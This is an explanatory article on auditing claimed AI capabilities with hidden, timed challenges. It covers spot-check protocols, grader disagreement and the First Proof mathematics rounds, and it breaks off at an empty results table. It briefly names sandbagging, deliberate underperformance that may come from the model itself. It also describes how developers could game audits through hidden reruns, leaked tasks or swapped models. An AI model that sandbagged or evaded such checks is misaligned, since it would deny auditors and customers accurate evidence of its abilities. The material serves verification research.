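# Timed, interactive tests of claimed AI capabilities in external audits

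## What a timed audit with hidden challenges is

In a timed audit with hidden challenges, an outside auditor tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. The auditor sets problems, called challenges, that neither the system nor the company that built it (the developer) has seen, allows a fixed time for the answers, and grades them by rules that both sides accepted before the test began.

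Suppose a developer claims that its system solves 80% of a certain class of programming tasks. A customer who wants to rely on the figure hires an auditor, who has one day to check it. The class may contain millions of tasks, too many for the auditor to try. The developer's own test results are little help, since the developer chose the tasks, ran the system and counted the successes. But the auditor can draw 100 tasks at random and see how many the system solves. The two sides agree that the claim passes if the system solves at least 70.

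A system that solves 80% of the class will pass this test about 99.4% of the time. This is the test's completeness, the probability that a true claim passes. A system that solves only 60% will pass about 2.5% of the time. Soundness is the guarantee that a false claim passes with at most a small, stated probability, which here is 2.5% if "false" means a true rate of 60% or less. The test gives no guarantee for rates between 60% and 80%, and a 70% system passes about 55% of the time. The tolerance gap is the distance between the rate that should pass and the rate that must fail, here 20 percentage points. Halving the gap takes roughly four times as many challenges.

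All these figures assume that the tasks are drawn fairly, that they are new to the system, and that the developer tests the same system the claim describes. Most of the protocol exists to make those assumptions true.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system. A timed audit is verification in this sense. The audits proposed in the paper are far wider and take in a company's security, governance records and interviews with staff, so a timed test could be only one part of them. Few people openly oppose outside checking in principle, but this agreement leaves the method almost entirely open. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum,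 an association of AI developers, accepts that such assessments may help to confirm claims "in appropriate contexts". The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies, goes further and calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption.

### The protocol in order

The auditor and the developer begin by wording the claim so that it can be tested, for example "solves at least 80% of tasks drawn from this class, in two hours each, with a code editor and no internet" rather than "good at programming". *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) formalizes such claims using a source of test inputs, a fixed model, and a yes-or-no rule that a grader applies to each input and output. The claimed figure is the share of inputs on which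 the answer is yes. Accuracy and the rate of harmful outputs both fit this form, and comparing several such rates covers most standard measures of fairness between groups.

The source of the inputs needs as much justification as the percentage. An auditor can collect real tasks, such as bug reports from working software projects, or have a program generate artificial ones. Generated tasks are easy to produce, but a result on them covers only that generator's tasks, and someone has to show separately that real bug reports resemble them. If the developer alone defines the class of inputs, it can also limit the class to whatever its system does well. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to set their own metrics and criteria.

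The developer then fixes the model version. Couteau and colleagues assume that nobody alters the model after this point, and they state that their guarantees don't cover an owner who could change it after learning the test. An auditor would want evidence that the model hasn't changed, such as a commitment. This is a published cryptographic fingerprint that reveals nothing about the model but will no longer match if the file changes. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) sets out a protocol for auditing AI systems that do research, in which an independent authority anchors records before the run so that a substituted model leaves a trace. The parties should also fix the harness, the software that manages the model's prompts, tools and memory, because a better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model.

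The auditor draws the challenges only at this point. The order matters because of contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in a system's training data. If 30 of the 100 tasks had leaked and the system reproduced their solutions, a system that could otherwise solve 60% of the tasks could expect to score 72 and pass. If training ended before anyone selected the tasks, the developer cannot have trained the system specifically for them. Where a program generates the tasks, Couteau and colleagues suggest letting a later public value, such as the outcome of a named lottery, determine which ones it produces. The parties settle everything else beforehand, including the rule that turns lottery numbers into tasks. Either party is unlikely to rig a lottery just to influence an audit. This method also protects the developer by preventing the auditor from picking unusually hard tasks.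 When people write the challenges by hand, the auditor has to keep them sealed until the test starts.

Limits on time, computing and tools apply from the moment the system receives the first task. In the example, the system might work on ten tasks at once, with two hours for each, so 100 tasks would take 20 hours and leave four hours for grading. A deadline gives the developer's staff less opportunity to solve the tasks themselves or train the model on them. It also makes the claim more specific, since the same system may solve more tasks with a week than with two hours. Tool limits need a means of enforcement. For web access, *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* describes a recording gateway that stores every query, the response time and the exact content that reached the model. An auditor can search those records for an answer copied from a page.

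While the test runs, the auditor collects the answers and logs every start. Without the log, a developer could hide failed attempts. If a developer with a 60% system secretly took the whole test 20 times, on a fresh draw each time, and submitted only the best result, its chance of at least one pass would rise from 2.5% to about 39%. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* lists missing starts among the abuses that independently held records expose.

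The auditor grades by the rule that the parties fixed at the outset. For programs, the rule may be mechanical, such as whether the submitted code passes a hidden set of checks. The parties should still decide in advance how to treat a late answer or a crashed machine, because either side will find a reason to reopen the question if the count is close to the pass mark. Human grading is harder. Couteau and colleagues point out that two graders with the same detailed instructions may still disagree about ambiguous outputs, and they treat the amount of disagreement as something the tolerance gap must be large enough to cover.

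A published audit includes the records as well as the score. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment should disclose: the system tested, its tools and harness, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on validity. The result applies only to the model, task source and grading rule used, so a change to any of them calls for a new audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to come with explicit conditions under which it expires. Once published, the challenges can't be reused, because later systems may have trained on them.

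### Three kinds of claim

The 80% claim is of the "at least this able" kind, which the developer has a motive to inflate because it may need a good result to sell access or win permission to deploy. Couteau and colleagues build their scheme around this motive. The owner, who benefits from the certificate, bears most of the burden of producing the evidence, and the auditor can check it without trusting the owner. The motive is also useful because it gives the developer a strong reason to supply good elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that bring out a system's best performance. For instance, a system that solves 55 tasks when it must answer at once might solve 75 when it can run its own code and correct the errors.

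The motive reverses when a developer claims that its system is "at most this able". The developer might state that the system solves no more than 5% of a class of tasks that involve breaking into computer networks, knowing that a higher figure could delay release or bring restrictions. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest in which safety teams face commercial pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. A low score can come from a weak system, poor elicitation, or sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the developer's design or by the model itself. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that tests of behaviour give only a lower bound on a model's potential for harmful behaviour. The same 100 tasks therefore support an "at least" claim much more directly than an "at most" claim.

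The remaining kind of claim is that the tested model is the same one users get. A company that passed with an expensive model could save money by serving a cheaper one. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that customers of a cloud service have no guarantee that its answers come from the intended model, and cannot feasibly rerun a large model themselves to check. The model can also change without bad faith. Reuel and colleagues note that developers often update commercial models and replace earlier versions without notice.

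A score cannot show which model produced it, because two different models may both solve 80 tasks out of 100. An outsider usually has only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs, as anyone can on a company's website, but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its internal states. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) offers a procedure for identifying an undisclosed model from outside, partly by how the model splits text into units. The procedure allows a verdict of "cannot attribute" when the evidence is thin.

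An auditor has a reason to be lenient about any kind of claim if the developer pays it and can replace it the next year. Brundage and colleagues ask for disclosure of financial ties and for standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

### Relatives of the method

This method of questioning comes from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a verifier with limited resources questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the idea to people who question language models. The model answers from a private state that the verifier cannot see, and the verifier keeps a record hidden from the model. The verifier may also choose its challenges at random, so that the model cannot predict the questions and prepare answers only to those.

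A timed audit with hidden challenges borrows three features from timed examinations: the questions stay secret until the start, everyone has the same time limit, and examiners write the marking scheme before they receive any answers. First Proof, a 2026 exercise in which mathematicians gave AI systems unpublished research problems and a deadline, is close to an examination in this sense.

The method borrows from red-teaming, which is adversarial testing by people who search for failures, the assumption that the other side may be hiding something. But the two produce different evidence. Red-teamers follow promising leads, and a single success proves that a failure exists, but a count of successes is not a rate, because red-teamers don't draw their attempts at random from a defined class. A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*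 (2026) argues that its weight depends on a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability, on which the searchers can show how often their procedure finds it. The same paper stresses that a measured rate depends on the elicitation, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling as well as on the model, so changing any of these can change the rate even when the model stays the same. This applies fully to timed audits, which is why auditors fix so much in advance.

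A published benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, usually available online, that researchers use to compare models. When the questions are public, they can end up in training data. Reuel and colleagues describe this happening by accident, when developers collect text from the web, and on purpose, to inflate a score. A developer that runs a benchmark in-house also decides when to run it, how many times, with which harness, and which result to announce. In a timed audit, the developer does not make those decisions. However, an auditor needs fresh challenges each time, whereas anyone can rerun a benchmark for the price of the computing. Two audits with handwritten problems are also comparable only if the problems were about equally hard.

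### Four views and three disputes

Specialists disagree about how to build these audits, and their proposals fall into four broad groups. Supporters of the interactive-proof view want the developer to do most of the testing and the auditor to check a small, unpredictable part of it. A second group favours unseen problems with a deadline, where experts write new questions that must be answered before anyone could have prepared for them. Supporters of the cryptographic view would protect both the test and the model by technical means, for example by running the audit in a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated area of a computer that its operator cannot read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that this lets outsiders verify which model ran and under what conditions. A fourth group would place auditors inside the company, with access close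 to an employee's.

They disagree about what a pass or a failure shows about a system's real ability, whether hidden problems prevent memorisation and gaming, and whether outsiders can test the models that companies have deployed.

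## The case for interactive proofs

An auditor normally has less money, computing power and technical staff than the developer it checks. Supporters of interactive proofs think the auditor can still verify the developer's claims, provided it asks random questions that the developer cannot predict.

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) introduced interactive proofs for mathematical statements. It contrasts proofs that can be "written down in a book", whose author must answer every possible question in advance, with proofs that can be "explained in class", where the listeners can interrupt. In its model, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that can only do fairly quick calculations. If the statement is true, an honest prover almost always succeeds (completeness). If it is false, no prover has more than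 a tiny chance of convincing the verifier (soundness). The verifier doesn't have to trust the prover or know anything about it, as long as the verifier can trust its own coin tosses.

### Ten coin flips

The best-known example comes from *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, first presented in 1986. A graph here is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can easily show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the renaming. Showing that they are not is much harder, because nobody knows a general way to write a short proof that every possible renaming fails, and two graphs with 20 points each have about 2.4 quintillion of them.

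Interaction avoids this problem by letting the verifier test the prover's claim that the two graphs are not isomorphic. The verifier secretly flips a coin to pick one of the graphs, renames its points at random, and sends the scrambled copy to the prover, who must say which graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful prover can always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, the copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess and will be right half the time. A guessing prover passes ten rounds with probability 1/1024 and twenty rounds with probability about one in a million.

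The random choice is essential. Goldreich and colleagues note that if the verifier tosses no coins, interactive proofs can establish nothing beyond what an ordinary written proof can. In the graph protocol the coin must also be secret, since a prover who could see it would pass every round without being able to tell the graphs apart. But Goldwasser and Sipser later proved that any statement with a hidden-coin proof also has a proof, with two extra messages, in which the prover sees every coin. In those proofs the prover sees each coin only after the verifier has tossed it, and so cannot prepare for it. Similarly, an auditor can safely publish some of its random choices but must keep others secret until the developer has answered.

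A capability claim is harder to test than a claim about graphs. When a claim about graphs is false, the prover can only guess, but a system whose developer claims it solves 80% of tasks will still get most challenges right if it actually solves 60%. One wrong answer also proves little, since a system that does solve 80% of tasks fails one in five. The auditor therefore has to estimate the system's success rate, which takes far more than ten challenges.

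### Proving an answer and proving a rate

Much recent work applying interactive proofs to AI concerns whether a single answer is right. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) give the example of a powerful AI system that writes code and a weaker, trusted system that must decide whether the code meets its specification. The weaker system couldn't have written the code, but it can ask questions about it. In prover-verifier games, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021, both sides are neural networks trained for their roles. The original version allows the prover only one message, which Hammond and Adam-Day show limits what it can prove. Their protocols let the verifier ask follow-up questions over many rounds. The verifier learns how to question the prover from examples with known answers, so its reliability on new cases depends on how well that training generalises.

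Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum developed self-proving models, which learn to produce answers along with proofs that pass a fixed verifier specified by people. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* explains that soundness then holds against every possible prover, but the model's ability to convince the verifier is measured only on average over some distribution of inputs. A user can therefore rely on any answer that passes, though the model may fail to prove many of its answers.

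A customer who wants to know whether one program works needs a proof of this kind. But a capability claim covers many tasks, and a proof that one program is correct doesn't show that the system can do the rest. If each solution in an audit came with a proof that a computer could check, nobody would have to grade the solutions by hand. The auditor would still have to draw the tasks at random and count how many were solved.

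PAC verification comes closer to what an audit needs. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff introduced it in 2021. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard of success in machine learning theory. The prover offers a model, and the verifier checks that the model's error rate is close to the lowest that any model in a given class could achieve. According to *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026), bounding the error to within η takes about 1/η² cases that the prover labels with the correct answers, plus about 1/η cases whose correct answers the verifier already has and the prover cannot see. For an η of 5 percentage points, that is about 400 cases for the prover and 20 for the verifier, ignoring constant factors. The verifier uses the hidden cases to catch a prover that reports false labels.

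However, PAC verification checks whether a model is nearly the best of its class, while an auditor usually needs to check only the developer's claim. If a developer claims 80%, the customer wants to know whether that figure is true, even if another model could reach 95%. Couteau and colleagues point out that their own protocols can verify any claimed rate, including a poor one.

### Certifying a success rate

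Let f(x) be 1 if the model's output on an input x meets the grading rule and 0 if it doesn't. Couteau and colleagues certify the probability that f(x) = 1 when x comes from the agreed source of inputs. This true rate is μ, and the developer's claimed rate is σ.

The claim should pass if the true rate μ is within ε_c of the claimed rate σ. It should fail if μ is more than ε_f from σ, whatever the developer does. The tolerance gap is g = ε_f − ε_c. Suppose the claimed rate is 90%, ε_c is 2 percentage points and ε_f is 12. The claim should then pass if the true rate is between 88% and 92%, and fail if it is below 78%. The gap is 10 points.

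The simplest protocol that meets these requirements is a spot-check:

1. The auditor draws about 1/g² inputs at random and sends them to the developer.
2. The developer runs the model on all of them, grades every output, and reports every result.
3. The auditor checks that the reported average is close enough to the claim.
4. The auditor picks about 1/g of the inputs at random, runs and grades these itself, and compares its results with the developer's.

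The order of the last steps makes the protocol sound. The developer reports all of its results before it learns which inputs the auditor will repeat. If it knew earlier, it could report honestly on those few inputs and lie about the rest.

Suppose the auditor sends 400 tasks. The system solves 320 (80%), but the developer reports 360 (90%). At least 40 of the developer's 400 reports must be false. The developer can't reduce that number by changing which results it misreports, because each solved task it reports as a failure requires another false success to keep the total at 360. A task picked at random therefore has at least a 10% chance of exposing a false report. If the auditor re-checks 29 randomly picked tasks, the chance of missing every false report is at most 0.9^29, or about 4.7%. That limit falls to about 4.2% if the auditor never picks the same task twice.

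If a system's true success rate is 80%, an honest report would show at least 360 successes in 400 evaluations less than once in a million audits, so a developer that wants to show 90% has to lie. By repeating 29 of the 400 evaluations, the auditor has a better than 95% chance of catching the lie. The auditor uses these 29 results to check whether the developer's reports are honest, and the full sample of 400 to measure the system's ability. An estimate of the success rate from the 29 alone would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the auditor could hardly tell 80% from 90%.

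The different growth rates have the same explanation. The random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of cases, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many cases, but finding a false report takes only twice as many checks when false reports are half as common. If the developer had reported 340 successes instead of 360, 5% of its reports would have been false and the auditor would have needed 59 checks instead of 29.

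A guarantee that covers every case takes more work than this example suggests. The developer may get a lucky sample and exaggerate only as far as the acceptance rule allows, so that few of its reports are false. Couteau and colleagues therefore ask for 8 ln(2/δ)/g² sampled inputs, where δ is the permitted chance of an unrepresentative sample, and have the auditor look for false reports at a rate of only g/4. The table applies their rule with δ at 5% and enough random re-checks for a 95% chance of catching false reports at that lower rate. A false claim then passes at most about 10% of the time.

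| Tolerance gap | Evaluations by the developer | Re-checks by the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 738 | 59 |
| 10 points | 2,952 | 119 |
| 5 points | 11,805 | 239 |
| 2 points | 73,778 | 598 |

The numbers are high partly because the formula uses worst-case assumptions throughout, and an exact calculation for a particular claim would often give smaller ones. The pattern across rows is more informative than the numbers themselves, because it shows that the auditor's saving grows as the gap narrows, from about 12 to 1 in the top row to more than 120 to 1 in the bottom row. Delegation is therefore most valuable for precise claims, and an auditor that only needs a rough answer may find it simpler to run all the tests itself.

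### Why the auditor cannot do less

Couteau and colleagues also prove that no protocol can improve on these growth rates. For the auditor's share of the work, suppose the claim is true, and someone secretly changes slightly more than a fraction g of the results so that it becomes false. The developer then behaves exactly as an honest developer would in the original case. The auditor sees no difference unless it happens to examine one of the changed results, which takes on the order of 1/g checks. More rounds of questions don't help, because the developer's answers are the same in both cases. The auditor and developer together need on the order of 1/g² evaluations, because distinguishing two nearby rates requires that much data.

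They also show that no protocol can guarantee that a true claim will pass if the two sides together examine only a small fraction of all possible inputs, because a good system may happen to draw the tasks it fails. To be fair to the developer, any contract that penalizes a failed audit should allow for this, for example with a second test on new tasks under error rates that the parties agreed on at the start.

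The 1/g² requirement does not apply to claims that a rate is exactly 0% or 100%. If a developer claims that its model never produces a certain kind of harmful output, the auditor can reject the claim after a single counterexample. To have a 95% chance of rejecting the claim when the true rate is above 5%, the auditor needs 60 random inputs, compared with 11,805 under the general formula. But a model that produces the output once in 10,000 cases will probably pass this test, even though the claim is false.

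The paper's more elaborate protocol reduces communication. The developer reports only the total, say 360 successes out of 400, instead of every result. The two sides then run a further proof that the total is right, in which the developer commits to more detailed figures before it learns which of them the auditor will examine. Couteau and colleagues acknowledge that the reduction is modest in the basic setting. In a capability audit, each evaluation might take hours of computing or expert grading, while sending 400 yes-or-no results takes almost no effort, so the plain spot-check would usually be good enough.

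### Real tasks, generated tasks and public seeds

Delegation reduces the number of evaluations the auditor carries out, but not always the number of tasks it has to find. If the tasks come from real use, such as bug reports or recorded conversations, the auditor must collect on the order of 1/g² of them itself. Couteau and colleagues prove that no interaction with the developer can lower this figure for claims away from 0% and 100%, because the developer might describe a population of tasks that doesn't exist, and only fresh samples can reveal that. This is a serious burden where good tasks are scarce, and it makes the method less appealing for expert-written problems.

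Generated tasks avoid the problem. A generator is a program that turns a string of random digits, called the seed, into a task. Both sides can run it, so the auditor can specify hundreds or thousands of tasks by sending one short seed. The auditor only has to generate the few tasks it re-checks, which reduces its use of the generator to about 1/g calls.

The seed can come from a lottery draw held after the parties have fixed everything else, or from a randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at regular intervals. Anyone can later reconstruct the same test set from the seed. The developer runs its model on the set once, and any number of auditors can check the results with about 1/g evaluations each.

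The same set of inputs can serve several claims. For a gap of 10 points and a 5% chance of an unrepresentative sample, one claim needs 2,952 inputs and ten claims need 4,794, about 62% more. This saves runs of the model, but if a new claim depends on human judgment, someone still has to grade the outputs again. All the grading rules must be set before the inputs are drawn, because a developer that could choose them afterwards would pick the ones on which its model happened to do well.

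The auditor can use public randomness, such as lottery numbers, to choose the test set, but it has to choose which reports to re-check with fresh randomness after the developer has submitted them. If the developer could tell from the lottery numbers which 29 of its 400 reports the auditor would re-check, it could lie freely about the other 371.

### When graders disagree

So far we have assumed that a mismatch between the auditor's result and the developer's means the developer lied, but with human graders it may only mean that two honest people judged the same output differently. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a similar problem when people check a model's arguments: adding checks makes false claims more likely to be rejected, but true claims too. If honest graders disagree on 1% of outputs and the auditor rejects the claim after any mismatch, an honest developer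 will pass all 29 checks only about 75% of the time.

The auditor can tolerate a few mismatches if it runs more checks. If it runs 100 and allows up to four mismatches, an honest developer passes more than 99% of the time. If a developer overstates its result by 10 points and grader disagreement happens to hide one of them, 9% of the checks will still produce mismatches, and the developer will pass about 4.7% of the time. The protection is the same as before, but the auditor does between three and four times as much work.

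Couteau and colleagues give a general bound on the average disagreement between the two graders, whose scores run from 0 to 1. If the graders disagree completely on at most a share ρ of outputs and differ by at most γ on the rest, their average disagreement is at most κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ. For example, if ρ is 2% and γ is 0.05, κ is 6.9 percentage points. If the grades are yes-or-no and match on all the remaining outputs, γ is zero and κ equals ρ.

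Disagreement shrinks the usable gap from g to g − 2κ, because it can make an honest developer's rate look κ worse to the auditor and a dishonest developer's rate look κ better. If the gap is 10 points and κ is 2, the usable gap is 6 points, and both sides have to do about 2.8 times as much work as they would without disagreement. If κ is 4, the usable gap is 2 points, and they have to do 25 times as much.

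At a κ of 5 points, none of the gap is left. For yes-or-no grades, Couteau and colleagues prove that when κ exceeds half the gap, no protocol works, however much effort goes into it. The same set of grades from an auditor could then fit both a claim that should pass and one that should fail. Better grading instructions may help an auditor of contested qualities, such as harmlessness or cultural appropriateness, more than a larger sample would.

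The protocol assumes κ rather than measuring it. To find out how much the two graders disagree, the parties would need to have both score a common set of outputs before the audit. The certified rate is also the one that the developer's grader would give, and the auditor's grader only checks it. If the developer's grader consistently scores a little too high, and the difference is within κ, the certified rate will also be too high.

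A related difficulty is that the mathematics treats the model as a fixed function, but many real AI systems give different answers to the same task on different runs. A re-check could then contradict an honest report even with a perfect grader. The parties could fix the model's internal random choices to make each run repeatable, or count the variation as part of κ and accept a larger test.

### Setting two provers against each other

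A rival has good reason to point out mistakes that a developer would want to hide. Canetti and colleagues use this rivalry in refereed learning. In the task they study most closely, a verifier must choose the better of two models and can question two competing provers, at least one of which is honest. Their motivating example is predicting how proteins interact. Finding one true answer may require making the proteins and imaging them under an electron microscope, so a protocol that needs even 20 true answers may be too expensive.

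In the basic version, the verifier draws a sample of cases and asks both provers for each model's prediction and the correct answer. If the provers agree on everything, the verifier can accept the data, because one of them is honest. If they disagree, the verifier picks one disputed value and checks it with its own experiment. Whoever got that value wrong must be the dishonest prover, so the verifier discards all of that prover's reports and uses the other's. Even if the provers disagreed on 37 of 1,000 cases, the verifier would run only one experiment.

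This takes far less work than 29 re-checks, but it relies on a stronger assumption. If both provers lie about different cases, the one that wins the single check may have lied about many others. Canetti and colleagues think the guarantees often hold when both provers act strategically with opposing goals, citing evidence from commercial systems that delegate computation and from AI debate, where two models argue for opposite answers before a judge. The evidence from debate is mixed. Hammond and Adam-Day describe a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which debate worked better than questioning a single adviser, but helped the judge relatively little compared with deciding alone.

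Canetti and colleagues also deal with models that are almost equally good. If two models make errors on 0.01% and 0.02% of cases, a random sample of ordinary size will probably contain no case on which they disagree. Canetti and colleagues therefore have the provers supply random cases from the set on which the models disagree, and give the verifier a way to confirm that the selection is fair. For simple right-or-wrong scoring, the chosen model's error rate is then at most 1 + ε times that of the better model, for any small ε the verifier chooses, and the verifier still needs the true answer for only one case.

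The hard computation falls to the provers, who may have to search every possible input if they know nothing special about the models. An input of 100 binary digits has more than 10^30 possibilities, and a prompt to a language model is much longer. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general protocol this precise can avoid exponential computation by the provers, even if they can inspect the models' code, unless certain problems that computer scientists believe to be hard turn out to be easy. The simpler version, which accepts a fixed margin of error, avoids this problem and looks much more practical for auditing.

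A competitor could act as the other prover in a capability audit, but it would need to run the developer's model on the sampled tasks, and the developer may not want to give it that access. The audit would also require that the competitor couldn't make a private deal with the developer. The concrete protocols choose between two models, so they would apply less directly to a claim that one system solves 80% of tasks than to a dispute over whose system is better.

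### What the guarantee depends on

The proofs hold against a developer that has unlimited computing power and already knows every result. However, they depend on several conditions that the protocols don't check.

The most important assumption is that the model stays the same. In the spot-check, the developer receives all 400 tasks before it reports anything. If it could train the model on those tasks first, it could truthfully report 360 successes, and all 29 re-checks would match its report. Couteau and colleagues' guarantees don't cover this, and they name it as one of the most important directions for further work. Random questions can expose false reports about a fixed model, but an auditor needs other tools, mainly cryptographic ones, to make sure the model stays fixed. A public test set makes the problem more pressing, because the developer can see every task as soon as the lottery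 numbers come out.

Generated tasks also have to resemble real ones. Couteau and colleagues measure the difference by τ, the largest amount by which the probability of any event can differ between the generated tasks and the real ones. If τ is 2 percentage points, a success rate certified on generated tasks can be off by at most 2 more points on real tasks. The rate within a small group of tasks can shift much more, by as much as 2τ/(β − τ) if the group makes up a share β of the generated tasks. With τ at 2% and β at 10%, that is 50 percentage points, which would make a claim about the group almost worthless. The protocols don't supply a value for τ, and finding one may take a large sample of real tasks, which the generator was supposed to make unnecessary.

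The guarantee also concerns an average. A system with a certified success rate of 80% might fail evenly across all tasks, or it might solve almost everything except one type of problem that it always gets wrong. The certificate would be the same. Couteau and colleagues make this point about robustness, meaning whether a model keeps its answer when someone slightly alters the input. Their method can certify how often random alterations change the answer, but it can't certify that none will. The average may be what matters to a customer buying a programming tool, but it is much less useful to someone worried about an attacker who will look for an input that makes the system fail.

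The auditor can break the average down by certifying a separate rate for each group of tasks, but rare groups need larger samples unless the generator can produce tasks from those groups directly. Someone must also identify each group before the tasks are drawn, since the grading rules must be fixed by then.

So far the case rests on theorems rather than experience with real audits. Couteau and colleagues say they want to connect the theory of proofs with the practical study of AI audits, and are not proposing an end-to-end usable auditing system. Their central spot-check needs no new technology, though, and an auditor could try it on any claim for which the auditor can draw fair tasks and repeat a few of the developer's evaluations.

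## The case for unseen problems with a deadline

Experts can't write thousands of good research problems, so the spot-check works poorly for some of the abilities people most want to know about. A second group of specialists would build the audit around a handful of new problems. Experts would write the questions and keep the answers secret, the system would have a time limit, and other experts would mark its work. With ten problems, any success rate has a wide margin of error. Supporters accept this because the questions come from real work and nobody has had a chance to prepare for them.

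The main example is First Proof, a project by research mathematicians that held three rounds in 2026. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) describe the ideal question as one that came up in a mathematician's own research, that the mathematician has since solved, and whose answer is not yet on the internet. Such questions are closer to a mathematician's job than contest problems are. Keeping the answers offline matters because current systems search the literature very well, so a correct answer might otherwise show only that the system had found it there.

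The question also needs a known solution. Famous open problems are less suitable, partly because lists of them are often out of date. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, describes a study that screened 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The study counted 13 as addressed, eight of which already had solutions in the literature. Failures on open problems are also hard to interpret, because the statement may be false or too hard for anyone to prove.

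FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, also uses unpublished problems, but each answer is a number or formula that a computer can mark. Most of the problems stay private, although OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to some of them. First Proof requires full proofs, which experts must read, and it publishes every problem after one use. Each round therefore needs new problems, and Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable ones a year.

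### February: ten questions and no referees

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from fields including algebraic topology, stochastic analysis and numerical linear algebra. Each question had a proof of roughly five pages or less. The organisers posted the answers in encrypted form and released them on 13 February. Until then, anyone could try any AI system on the questions, with internet access and as much computing as they could afford.

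Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) write in *First Proof Second Batch* that the organisers set no enforced rules for the first round and did not grade the solutions. The organisers only asked that participants ideally share complete transcripts. Some press reports nonetheless describe a strict ban on human help. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, for example, states that all mathematical ideas had to come from the AI.

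Before publication, the organisers had also tried about 20 questions on public models from Google and OpenAI and kept ten. They allowed one attempt per question, with no follow-up, and found that the best public systems struggled with many of the questions. The Greek outlet Gazzetta reports in *Πέρασε η AI το πιο δύσκολο τεστ μαθηματικών* that the systems produced convincing-looking proofs for all ten problems, but only those for the ninth and tenth were correct, and one of these was almost identical to an existing proof.

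The companies claimed much more. Google DeepMind reported that its mathematics research agent, Aletheia, had solved six problems according to a majority of the experts it consulted, though they disagreed about one of the six. OpenAI said in one statement that five of its proofs were probably correct and in another that six were. The two statements differed on problem 2. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the effort as a one-week side project that mostly involved querying a model still in training, and conceded that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired". According to The Sociable, mathematicians who were experts in the relevant fields worked alongside the models.

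The jump from two to six could be due to a better model or to human help, even help that includes no mathematical ideas. Suppose a model solves a problem on 30% of its attempts. If it makes five independent attempts and an expert picks out a correct one whenever there is one, the success rate rises to 83%. That rate measures the model and the expert together, even though the expert wrote none of the proof. Gazzetta reports that several outside submissions followed long exchanges between people and models, and that Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked where human thinking ends and the machine's begins in such cases.

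The disputes over correctness were just as hard to settle. Mathematicians soon found a possible gap in at least one of OpenAI's six proofs, but no referees had agreed to rule on it. The February round had unseen problems, secret answers and a deadline, but these were not enough to verify either company's claim. The organisers had called the round an experiment rather than a benchmark, and they used it to design the next one.

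### June: the organisers run the tests

For the second round, the organisers collected ten new problems with proofs of at most eight pages. Contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with any AI system unless the service retained no data, and not to work for AI companies during the project. They also recorded beforehand what was new in their proof, how it worked and how hard they thought the problem was.

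In late April the contributors tried their problems on several public models, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of the models solved any of the ten problems in the final set. The organisers dropped two other candidates, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and the other because a model found a reference from which the answer followed quickly. The final ten were therefore screened against AI models, and a system might well do better on research questions that weren't.

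The organisers then ran every test themselves on rented cloud computers. Each system received all ten problems and had 24 hours to work on them with no further input. It could use as much computing as its makers wished. Every entry had to be a public model or a harness that called public models. First Proof had the right to publish each entry's code, output and logs. The organisers describe the systems' autonomy as "not verified" in February and "near-guaranteed" in June.

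These conditions also meant that the best-supervised test left out the systems with the strongest claims. Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* lists Aletheia and the unreleased full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos as notable absences. Scientific American had described the companies' internal efforts in February as "vastly outperforming their public models".

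Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard to mark the answers, which were labelled with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger instead of the systems' names. At least two referees read each of the 39 submissions. The editors then gave each submission a single verdict: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as passes. To separate minor from major revisions, referees asked themselves whether they would trust a competent mathematician's correction of the error without checking it.

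Counting the editors' verdicts gives the following results.

| System | Main model | Passes out of 10 | Computing cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
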